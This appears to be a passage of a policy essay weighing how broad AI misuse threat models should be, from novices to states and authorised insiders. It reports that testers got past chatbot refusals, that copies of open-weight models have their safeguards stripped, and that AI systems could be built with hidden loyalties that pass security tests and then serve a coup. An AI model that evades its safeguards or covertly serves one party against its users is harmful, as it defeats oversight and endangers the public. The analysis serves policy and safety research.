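One argument for covering only attackers with ordinary resources is that developers should concentrate on the attackers they have a realistic chance of stopping. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says it is "much easier" to prevent misuse by customers and protect weights from hacker groups than to protect them from states.

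Recent tests suggest that safeguards do not yet reliably stop even attackers with ordinary resources. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Forbes BiH's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini i Grok za manje od 12 sati*, the investigators needed less than 12 hours to get usable plans from each, either for bombings with many casualties or for attacks on the power grid. Their requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got around these with known techniques. Experts judged most of the plans feasible, though some had serious flaws, such as inaccurate maps. The GAO acknowledged that the test was not a scientific comparison of the chatbots. Anthropic replied that it had greatly improved its safeguards since the tests in the spring.

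Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, ran a larger test, reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The group put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models, and three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The test measured whether models gave the information, not whether a person could have acted on it.

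These results don't refute the argument for starting with weak attackers. A company that can't stop a patient amateur is unlikely to stop a state, so it makes sense to fix the easier problem first. The results for altered models are more damaging to the argument. Every model with its safeguards removed failed the test. One of Meta's small open-weight models scored 97 out of 100 before the removal and about 3 afterwards. The tools are free, and small models take only minutes to alter. In September 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 collections of model files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

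One skilled person, possibly with no violent intent, can therefore remove the safeguards for thousands of unskilled people. A threat model that covered only what novices could do by themselves would leave this person out. For an open-weight model, even a narrow threat model has to assume that the attacker starts with a copy whose safeguards have been removed.

### Easier tests and fewer refusals

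A narrow scope also gives testers a clearer task. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a minimal pass-or-fail standard for safeguards against a fixed set of readily accessible techniques for evading them. Several leading models currently fail it. Novices are also easier to recruit for uplift trials than state weapons scientists, and the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement among its members only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. In February 2026 Anthropic warned, as quoted by Zhang, that ruling out that a model has reached its next weapons threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

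How easily a company can test for a risk doesn't indicate how large the risk is. A company could know exactly how much its model helps students and have no idea how much it helps a weapons laboratory, where one success might kill far more people. It could disclose this and ask a government to examine the rest, but Hersman and Nelson explain that this would be difficult because governments have the classified intelligence but lack the companies' data on suspicious users and detailed knowledge of the models. A developer that left strong attackers to the government would still have to collect and share information about them. Hersman and Nelson also think the narrow focus has left threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

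Legitimate researchers have a more direct interest in a narrow scope. Casper points out that a model that is good at harmless virology can probably also help someone create a dangerous pathogen, so developers have to give up some usefulness to reduce the risk. If they block only what would help a novice, specialists can still get answers to specialised questions. Qi Haotian, whose essay appears in the same collection as Chan's, warns that broad restrictions could hold back legitimate innovation and widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries.

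A narrow scope reduces the burden on researchers only if safeguards can tell a novice's question from a specialist's, and some can't. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), methods that remove knowledge from a model ignore context, so a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as a terrorist. A developer could check customers' identities and give verified researchers more help, but those researchers would first have to prove who they are.

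### What people can buy changes

A limit of "materials they can buy" loosens as prices fall. In a hypothetical case where a piece of laboratory work costs $1 million today and the price halves every year, the work would first fit within the second-lowest of Zhang's five budget bands (up to $50,000) after five years, when it would cost $31,250. A small group could then afford work that once required a wealthy organisation, although the wording of the threat model would not have changed.

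AI changes the limit faster still, because AI models are among the things people can buy or download. If open-weight models stay six months to a year behind the best closed models, a private individual can soon run a model about as good as one that a leading company recently offered only with filters. *AI and Cheap Weapons* says that technical, financial and logistical barriers, along with nonproliferation efforts, have kept nuclear and biological weapons in the hands of a few states. A better model mostly lowers the technical barrier, so a group with the same money and materials could do more harm.

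The limit also depends on who is buying. O'Hanlon favours screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. A supplier that does this might sell to a university but not to a stranger. If suppliers in another country don't screen, the stranger might order from them instead. An AI developer doesn't control these rules, but a change in any of them could bring a new attacker within the scope of its threat model.

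A developer could deal with much of this by replacing the word "purchasable" with a dated list of equipment, services and prices, and by stating which checks it assumes suppliers carry out. It would have to update the list often. If it followed the review interval the IAEA suggests for nuclear sites, the next review could come after open-weight models had caught up with the models it last tested.

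### A state agent posing as a novice

A rule against helping novices would also stop some state agents. If the filter is based only on the content of the request, an intelligence officer who opens an ordinary account and asks a beginner's question about a weapon gets the same refusal as a beginner. This could matter for a government whose weapons programme is short of trained staff.

A well-trained agent has little use for answers written for novices, though, and would do better to pose as a legitimate researcher. Under the narrow scope, a developer might answer a difficult virology question because no novice could use the answer. This spares real virologists from unnecessary refusals, but it helps the agent just as much. If the developer blocked the question to stop the agent, it would lose one of the main advantages of a narrow scope.

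The rule might also never take effect, because a threshold based only on novices would require no additional safeguards for a model that is useless to beginners but valuable to experts. An agent would then not have to pose as anyone. Identity checks on customers would help against false names and stolen accounts, but a government could also use a real scientist with a university post.

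## The case for including states and well-funded groups

Supporters of a wider scope want threat models to cover states and well-funded groups because these attackers can do far more with a model's answers than novices can. They already have the laboratories, staff and money to cause the largest harms with AI's help, so a developer that leaves them out of its threat model could block every novice and still contribute to a pandemic.

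Biosecurity and national security researchers increasingly name states alongside weaker attackers. According to Anadolu Agency, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) warned in June 2026 that AI could significantly strengthen criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states. CSER's researchers considered cybercrime perhaps the most immediate danger and thought current models offered only limited help with biological and chemical weapons. Much of their warning is about sophisticated attacks becoming cheap enough for many more people, so it supports adding states to a threat model more than putting them first. Some researchers who study only weak attackers also accept that states matter. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus, and it recommends a separate analysis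 of biological misuse by states.

### Ngo's argument about military programmes

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) objected to the usual picture of biological misuse, in which a company publishes a model and terrorists use it to build a weapon. He thinks military programmes are probably behind most of the worst biological weapons. He said that planners who start from military attackers might reach the opposite conclusion on some questions, such as open-weight release.

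The danger of publishing a model's weights depends on whether the attackers are terrorists or states. Publication looks dangerous if terrorists are the threat, because it gives them a model without safeguards that they could not have built. But a state that wants a biological weapon will have capable AI, and will use it for attack, whether or not a company publishes its model. If states are the threat, publication therefore adds little danger, and it makes the world safer overall because it helps people working on defence.

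The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, which supports including states. But a state can build a weapon and never use it. Hiebert writes in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia may all have some ability to make biological weapons, but thinks states are unlikely to use them because they are so unwieldy and imprecise. Better design tools could make states more willing to use these weapons by making them easier to control.

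The claim that states will have capable AI anyway is much more plausible for China than for the other three, which may depend on models developed elsewhere. An open-weight release could give those three capable AI they would otherwise lack.

It is also uncertain whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. In cybersecurity, Zhang points out, defenders have to guard against every flaw while an attacker needs only one, and defenders cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them fully in critical systems. Early polling suggests that experts increasingly expect attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term. In biology, a developer could give vaccine makers and public health agencies access through vetted accounts without publishing anything, but their access would then depend on the company and its government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut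 off foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily (2026). A foreign vaccine institute that relied on either model would have had to find another, but it could have kept using its own copy of an open-weight model.

Even if publication did help defenders against states, it would still help terrorists. *The Dangers of AGI*, an essay on an online forum, expresses the hope that the worst weapons will require a state's resources, because "otherwise decentralization is going to be catastrophically bad". In the invented figures used earlier to compare attackers, whether publication saves lives overall depends on how many people weak actors could kill at a time. State programmes caused 50,000 expected added deaths a year, so publication would save 2,500 lives a year if it improved defences enough to cut that by 5%. Weak actors who could kill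 only 1,000 people at a time caused 90 expected deaths, so publication would still save lives overall if it tripled that total. But weak actors who could kill 10 million people at a time caused 900,000 expected deaths, and a 0.3% increase would cancel the benefit.

Ngo observed that people who worry about small attackers fear that AI will spread too widely, while people who worry about large ones fear that too few organisations will control it. He did not recommend open release. He wanted the field to find an approach that works for both instead of splitting into two camps. His argument is therefore a good reason to check a policy against both kinds of attacker, rather than to replace terrorists with states.

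### A higher ceiling of harm

AI can make an attack that is already possible easier, which mainly helps people who could not carry it out before. It can also increase the largest harm that anyone could cause. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasised that language models make biological knowledge available to more people. Others focused on biological design tools (specialised AI programs for biological research), which they thought might increase what sophisticated actors can do.

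An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that AI systems can design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural ones, and can help make viruses resistant to existing treatments. Somebody still has to make and test each design, so a team with its own laboratory has the most to gain. Increasing the number of people a successful attack could kill also raises expected harm, even if no attack becomes more likely to succeed. If the five state programmes in the invented example could kill 20 million people per success instead of 10 million, their expected toll would double to 100,000 deaths a year.

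There is only weak evidence that AI has already raised the upper limit of what attackers can do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI is more likely to give experts speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than fundamentally new abilities. Zhang reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's expert testers similarly found that Claude Opus 4.6 made researchers much more productive but did not produce truly novel insights. That finding is about one language model and may not apply to design tools or later models. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

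Faster testing alone can make a team more likely to succeed at building a difficult weapon. Suppose each design that a team tests has an independent 1% chance of working. A team that tests one design a month for three years has about a 30% chance of at least one success. If AI let the same team test one a week, it would test 156 designs and its chance would be about 79%. Most of the benefit would go to teams that could afford to build and test that many designs.

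NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that companies are increasingly keeping valuable biological data to themselves. It warns that the most powerful tools could end up with a few well-resourced organisations, and that outsiders could know less about what those tools can do. A threat model based on public tests with novices would not reflect such a change.

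### States that lack top specialists

The largest powers already have their own experts and AI, so the counterfactual argument for leaving out states is strongest for them. A middle-sized state might have money, secure laboratories and no police trying to stop it, but only a few people who know how to design a weapon. Recruiting foreign specialists is slow, and an intelligence agency might notice. If a model could supply the missing expertise, it would remove the state's main obstacle. Anthropic's current upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns this kind of shortage.

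The same advice could matter more to such a state than to an individual. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises the chance of completing the design stage from 10% to 50%. A state with a 60% chance of completing all the other stages would see its overall chance rise from 6% to 30%. An individual with a 0.1% chance of completing the other stages would go from 0.01% to 0.05%. Both become five times as likely to succeed, but the state gains 24 percentage points and the individual gains 0.04. It would take 600 such individuals to add as many expected successes as the one state. This assumes that the state is trying to build a weapon, and very few states may be doing so.

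### Proxies and wealthy groups

States can also pass weapons, training or money to groups that fight on their behalf. Fear of this shaped American policy after 11 September 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recounts how senior officials, preoccupied with state sponsors of terrorism, pushed for attacks on countries such as Iraq, which had concealed a weapons programme in the 1980s. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no stockpiles of such weapons. Planners who worry about state sponsors can therefore badly overestimate what a particular state could supply.

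A government also takes an enormous risk if it hands a biological weapon to a group it cannot fully control. Giving that group a way around a chatbot's filters, or an altered copy of a model, would be cheaper and easier to deny. Terrorists may also benefit without a deliberate transfer. The CSIS study by Byman and Subrahmanian explains that they usually adopt technology that is already on sale, widely used or proven by states and private industry. War could make deliberate transfers more common. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), more conflict among smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, though this is the most uncertain of the effects it considers.

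Some non-state groups don't need a sponsor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum Shinrikyo to argue that AI could help terrorists carry out attacks that only states could manage before. A wealthy cult may have its own laboratory and trained members, as a state does, but no territory or population that another country could threaten, so the prospect of retaliation would not deter it. Neither GovAI's analysis of individuals and very small groups nor an analysis of state programmes would cover a cult with 40 scientists.

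### Three ways to get a model's help

A developer's influence over a strong attacker depends on how the attacker gets the model.

| How the attacker gets help | What the developer can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account, or takes over someone else's | Check identities, refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts, limit access to the strongest models | Reliably recognise a trained agent with a plausible job, or stop the agent from moving to another company |
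| Steals the weights | Make theft slower and more expensive, and limit which employees and AI agents can reach the weights | Monitor or withdraw the copy after the theft |
| Uses an open-weight model or builds its own | Decide whether to publish its own weights | Control what other developers publish or what a state trains for itself |

States use ordinary accounts. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a group that was most likely Chinese and state-sponsored used agents based on Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. A developer has the most control over this kind of use because it handles every request. It can also decide not to offer a model to the public. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find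 and exploit unknown security flaws.

A developer can act against theft only before the weights leave its computers. *Regulating AI Agents* adds the newer concern that attackers could hijack the AI agents a company uses internally and use them to steal its models.

Open-weight models limit how much a company can hinder an attacker by refusing to help. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A weapons programme that lost its account could have switched to a free model and lost little of the ability this test measures. The gap may be larger for the strongest models or for other kinds of work, so a developer would have to measure it again before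 assuming that its refusals make no difference.

### How much a company can do

A developer could study how much its model would help a state programme without promising to stop that programme. Critics of a wider scope point out that no company can defeat a major power determined to steal or misuse its model, but nuclear planners deal with a similar problem by assessing more attackers than they require an operator to defeat. The study's results could affect whether the developer publishes the weights and could give governments an early warning. The study would be of little use, though, if the developer had already decided to release the model regardless of the results.

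Setting priorities is harder. A safety team that has to consider every attacker from a teenager to a superpower could spend its whole budget on the superpower and still fail to stop it, while neglecting cheap measures that would stop the teenager. Ranking attackers by expected harm doesn't solve this, because a guess that a state attack would kill 10 million people nearly guarantees that states will come first. The team could instead compare what each safeguard would achieve for its cost, which would let it order its work even when it can't rank the attackers. Better account monitoring might hinder several kinds of attacker, while protection against an operation that a state treats as a top priority might cost a great deal and affect only one route of attack.

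Companies also have good reason to avoid making foreign policy. A Belfer Center report on AI and biology says that the United States must keep its lead over "strategic competitors", but a Chinese developer would name very different competitors. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting activities instead of nationalities. If it refuses to help anybody make a biological weapon, it is following a ban that most governments have accepted. Cyberattacks are harder to handle this way because many governments consider some of their own hacking legitimate. If a company helps one country's intelligence service find flaws and blocks another's, it has taken a side, even if it is only obeying the law at home. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that a government may make this decision for a company, but a rule against all foreign users also blocks allies and harmless researchers.

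### Including well-resourced teams but not top-tier states

A threat model could include well-resourced teams but leave out the strongest states. It might cover a team of 20 people with relevant doctorates, their own laboratory and $5 million, whether they worked for a cult, a criminal organisation or a middle-sized government. Meta and Anthropic already describe similar teams in their policies. The model would leave out a programme with several of the world's leading specialists and almost unlimited funds.

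This scope covers the groups for which the counterfactual argument is weakest, because they have laboratories and money but may lack crucial expertise. It is also easier to test, since a developer can hire people with doctorates to act as such a group but cannot realistically recreate a secret national programme. The scope also limits how much the developer has to spend on protecting its weights.

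The limit only works if it applies to the resources behind each operation. A major power could assign 20 scientists and $5 million to a deniable project, and that project should count even though the country is top-tier. Which states are strongest also depends on the field. A government with excellent hackers may have few virologists, so it could fall outside the scope for cyberattacks but inside it for biology.

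Leaving out top-tier states would change little for requests through ordinary accounts, because a filter that blocks a dangerous question from the 20-person team would also block it from a superpower's scientists. It matters more for theft, because protection against the strongest intelligence services costs far more than protection against criminals. It also matters for testing, because a trial with a 20-person team would not measure how much a model speeds up a top-tier state's programme.

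## The case for including governments and companies with authorised access

Supporters of the widest scope want threat models to include governments and company leaders with authorised access, because the developer's defences do not restrict that access and they could do great harm with it. A government with a contract does not need its intelligence officers to pose as researchers or steal the weights, and a developer's chief executive can simply instruct the staff.

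Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the word "misuse" covers two different threats. In one, weak actors such as terrorists become able to do far more damage. This is a serious problem only if AI helps defenders less than it helps attackers. In the other, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A president might use AI to seize total control of the state, then watch the population so closely that nobody could organise against the new regime. The head of an AI company might use the company's most advanced systems to take power personally.

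Shlegeris worries that people justify work on misuse by pointing to terrorists, then suggest that the same work deals with all the major misuse risks. A developer that believed this could spend heavily on filters and neglect the danger from people in power.

### What refusals can do about people in charge

A model's refusals restrict ordinary customers, but a chief executive can ask the engineers for a version without them, and a government can demand one as a condition of a contract. Protecting the weights from theft does not help against people who already have permission to use them. Shlegeris suggests stronger security against insiders, and more transparency at AI companies so that a small group cannot conspire unnoticed.

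Someone who replied to Shlegeris thought refusals would still hinder an executive. If the standard model reliably refused to help with a takeover, the executive would need a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse harmful instructions. The company could strictly control access to that version, such as by requiring approval from several people, and let everyone use the standard model freely. If the standard model were easy to trick, the company would have to restrict or monitor the standard model too, which would make the executive's legitimate work much slower.

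This reply is convincing for obviously criminal requests, provided that someone other than the executive controls the helpful-only model. But the same person conceded that refusals would be nearly useless against more ordinary abuses of power, such as increased surveillance of dissidents. Sorting a million messages by political opinion looks much the same whether the customer is a polling company or the secret police. Another participant added that insider controls do not stop the people officially in charge. A government could take over the company and appoint the people who approve access. That participant thought any solution would probably have to be political.

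A minor episode from 2025 shows how a trusted customer can get past refusals. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's work. This was sensible for a public health agency, but it depended on Anthropic's judgement of the customer.

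### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

The first is replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A president who orders the army to arrest the legislature depends on many officers, any of whom might refuse or warn the public. If AI systems loyal only to the president did the officers' work, this obstacle would disappear. Suppose a coup needs 50 commanders, each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. If AI replaces 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all obey is about 59%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent, but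 the example shows why replacing most of them could matter even if some stayed.

The leader of an AI project could also build systems with hidden loyalties, so that they serve the leader instead of their official users. For example, military robots might pass the army's security tests and then take part in a coup once deployed. In this case, the government's supplier would be attacking it.

Finally, a few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to gain enough power to stage a coup. Safeguards against weaker attackers can add to this danger. When Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their best hacking models to selected customers, they keep the models from criminals but also give those customers an advantage over everyone else.

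Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the most advanced systems, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and enforcing rules against misuse within AI projects. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace soldiers and officials, or on a small group keeping a large lead over everyone else. AI may be able to take over surveillance work before it can replace soldiers, because analysing records requires no robots and errors are less likely to kill someone immediately.

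### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute that involved surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

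In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense One (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Department made similar language standard for all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He thought that weapons that can select and attack targets without human involvement might eventually be vital for defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed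 picture of anyone's life.

The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

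Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the Department obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". The Department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

If Parnell's account was accurate, the restrictions would not have prevented anything the Department wanted to do at the time. The two sides mainly disagreed about who should set the limits and whether existing law was enough.

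The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, which had also decided *Siegel*, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the Department considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront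 enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Department can still bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

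On 20 November Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. This list is broader than the two restrictions Judge Lin described as undisputed.

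### Who controlled Claude

Anthropic's restrictions gave it much less control than the phrase "veto power" suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used Claude. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it might never have known if an official had broken the agreement.

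Anthropic had more influence before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but that the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The Department feared that a supplier could build its own wishes into a system the armed forces rely on, which resembles the danger of hidden loyalties. Judge Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly. But a military that depends on any company's AI has good reason to check for hidden behaviour. Both Anthropic, as supplier, and the Department, as customer, were treating the other as a possible threat even though it was an authorised party.

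### When lawful use counts as misuse

A government could legally buy location records and use AI to build a profile of every citizen. Whether this counts as misuse depends on how misuse is defined.

Google DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on the developer's wishes, so the profiling would be misuse if the developer's terms banned it. A government with enough bargaining power could therefore make the profiling a permitted use by negotiating a contract for "all lawful uses", without changing its effect on citizens.

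A definition based on the law gives companies a limit that legislators have chosen. California's SB 53 takes this approach by exempting lawful federal activity. But governments make and interpret the law, which weakens this limit. The leaders of a successful coup could declare their actions legal, and even a government with no such ambitions may rely on laws written before the technology existed.

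A third option is to define misuse by its effects, whoever causes them. This would cover the profiling regardless of the contract or the law, but someone would still have to decide which effects are harmful enough, and most existing thresholds count only casualties and money. A surveillance programme that silenced all political opposition might kill fewer than 50 people and cause no property damage. The EU Code of Practice could cover such a programme because it also mentions harm to fundamental rights and society. A threat model that includes authorised users therefore needs some measure of lost political freedom, or it would ignore much of the harm that powerful governments might do.

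### Elected governments and private companies

People who would exclude authorised users from threat models argue that elected governments already answer to voters, legislatures and courts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Judge Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's chief executive is unelected, and another company might restrict the armed forces for much worse reasons.

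The accountability argument is strongest when people can find out what their government is doing. Anthropic knew that the government had punished it, sued, and won one of its cases about six months later. A person under secret surveillance may never learn enough to sue. Judges are also cautious about military matters. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it was reluctant to manage how the Department obtains AI during a war. Accountability also doesn't protect against a leader who uses AI to abolish elections, or against a customer government that has never held elections.

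Private companies lack the standing to direct a country's armed forces, but they can refuse to sell a product for a particular use. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei accepted that the Department could choose another supplier. They disagree about whether a company may remain a supplier while keeping some limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei's defence that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and not "operational decision-making". This distinction is reasonable because a general can plan around a limit agreed in advance, but not around a supplier that might intervene during a battle.

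Such a refusal may achieve little if other companies accept the work. Hegseth said many of the Department's suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. One company's limits might still delay a dangerous programme or draw public attention to it, but they cannot replace a law that applies to every supplier.

Critics can also object that a threat model covering everyone from a lone extremist to the developer's own chief executive is too broad to guide decisions. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, argued that the court had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If every supplier of an unpredictable model is a risk, the risk label does not help the Pentagon choose between them.

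A developer can avoid this problem by naming what it fears each authorised user might do and who could prevent it. Anthropic's policy already calls for controls that would bind a chief executive, and a company's board could enforce them by deciding who may use a helpful-only model. For a military customer, the contract could ban specific uses and let an independent government inspector read the risk scores. The inspector could then investigate possible violations without showing the company secret operations. This would still depend on the inspector staying independent, and a government planning a coup would probably try to end that independence first.

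## What money, equipment and materials large attacks have required

The narrow scope makes most sense if people with little money and no laboratory could cause a catastrophe. The wider scopes make most sense if an attacker needs a large budget, trained staff or privileged access. Past attacks provide some evidence about what an attacker needs, but the answer depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

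### What terrorist plots have cost

The five money bands are based mainly on past attacks, though Zhang also checked them against current prices for laboratories, hacking tools and computing. The main source for the lower bands is Oftedal's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015), a Norwegian defence study of 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Zhang reports that nearly all of these plots cost less than $50,000.

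Oftedal estimated that 30 of the 40 plots cost under $10,000, including three that the authorities stopped before the cell had spent anything. Five cost between $10,000 and $20,000. Three cost more than $20,000: the Madrid train bombings of 2004, a planned attack on a Christmas market in Strasbourg, and a series of bombings in France in 1995 and 1996. Oftedal could not estimate the cost of the other two, so at most five plots could have cost more than $50,000.

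The estimates cover travel, training, weapons, vehicles and rented workshops, but not the cell members' food and lodging. They also leave out what larger organisations spent on the training camps that many cells relied on. For a plot that the police stopped early, Oftedal counted only what the cell had already spent. Two of the thwarted plots had much bigger budgets than the amounts counted. Al-Qaeda had allowed up to $50,000 for an attack on the US embassy in Paris, and the leader of a British cell expected a plot involving radioactive material to cost about $128,000.

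The sample is also narrow. Oftedal chose the best-documented cells out of 110, and all of them were jihadist. The sample ends before the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which nine men struck three locations almost at once. Hegghammer, in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, ranks that operation among the most complex terrorist operations ever carried out in Europe. Even so, Bauer and Levitt (2022), in *Funding in Place*, describe a trend towards individuals and small cells that fund themselves.

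More money did not make these cells more likely to carry out their plans. Of the cells that financed themselves entirely, 53% launched an attack, compared with 21% of those with some outside support. Oftedal's explanation is that self-financed cells were smaller, planned simpler attacks and had no financial ties to known terrorists that might have exposed them. Still, almost a third of the cells were short of money.

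A cheap attack can cross California's legal threshold for catastrophe. In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, enough to cross it on deaths alone. The British government's official account put the cost at less than £8,000 (about $14,000 at the time) and found no evidence of outside funding. People with ordinary resources have therefore already caused harm on that scale without AI. But the deadliest of the 40 plots in Oftedal's sample, in Madrid, killed about 190 people, so none of them was near the threshold if catastrophe means thousands of deaths.

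### What the September 2001 attacks cost

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed thousands of people and cost the plotters $400,000 to $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*. Zhang's figure of about $900,000 appears to be the upper end of that range converted to 2026 dollars, which would make the lower end about $720,000.

Roughly $300,000 of the money for the September 11 attacks passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts, or about $16,000 for each of the 19 men. They spent it mainly on flying lessons, living expenses and travel, none of which looked unusual to the banks.

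The Commission's staff didn't count the training camps where al-Qaeda selected and prepared the hijackers as a cost of the plot, because the camps would have existed without it. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the Commission's estimate that al-Qaeda's budget before the attacks was about $30 million a year (about $54 million today). The plot therefore belongs in Zhang's middle band ($50,000 to $1 million), but al-Qaeda itself belongs in the top one.

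The hijackers also did not pay for the aircraft, the most destructive things they used. Airlines had bought those, and the hijackers needed only tickets, some training and a willingness to die. Similarly, an AI developer pays to train a model and users pay only for access, so an attacker's spending can be a tiny fraction of the cost of what the attacker uses.

### Four cases compared

The table sets these attacks beside three biological or chemical cases. The money figures are in 2026 dollars.

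| Case | People | Money | Facilities | Time | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | About 10,000 members in Japan; roughly a dozen carried out the attacks | About $69 million for the sarin programme | Its own production sites, among about two dozen properties | About five years | About 20 from sarin; none known from biological releases |
| Soviet biological programme | Tens of thousands of staff | A state budget, with no reliable public total | A national network of institutes, factories and test sites | More than 60 years | At least 66 in one accident; no confirmed use in war |
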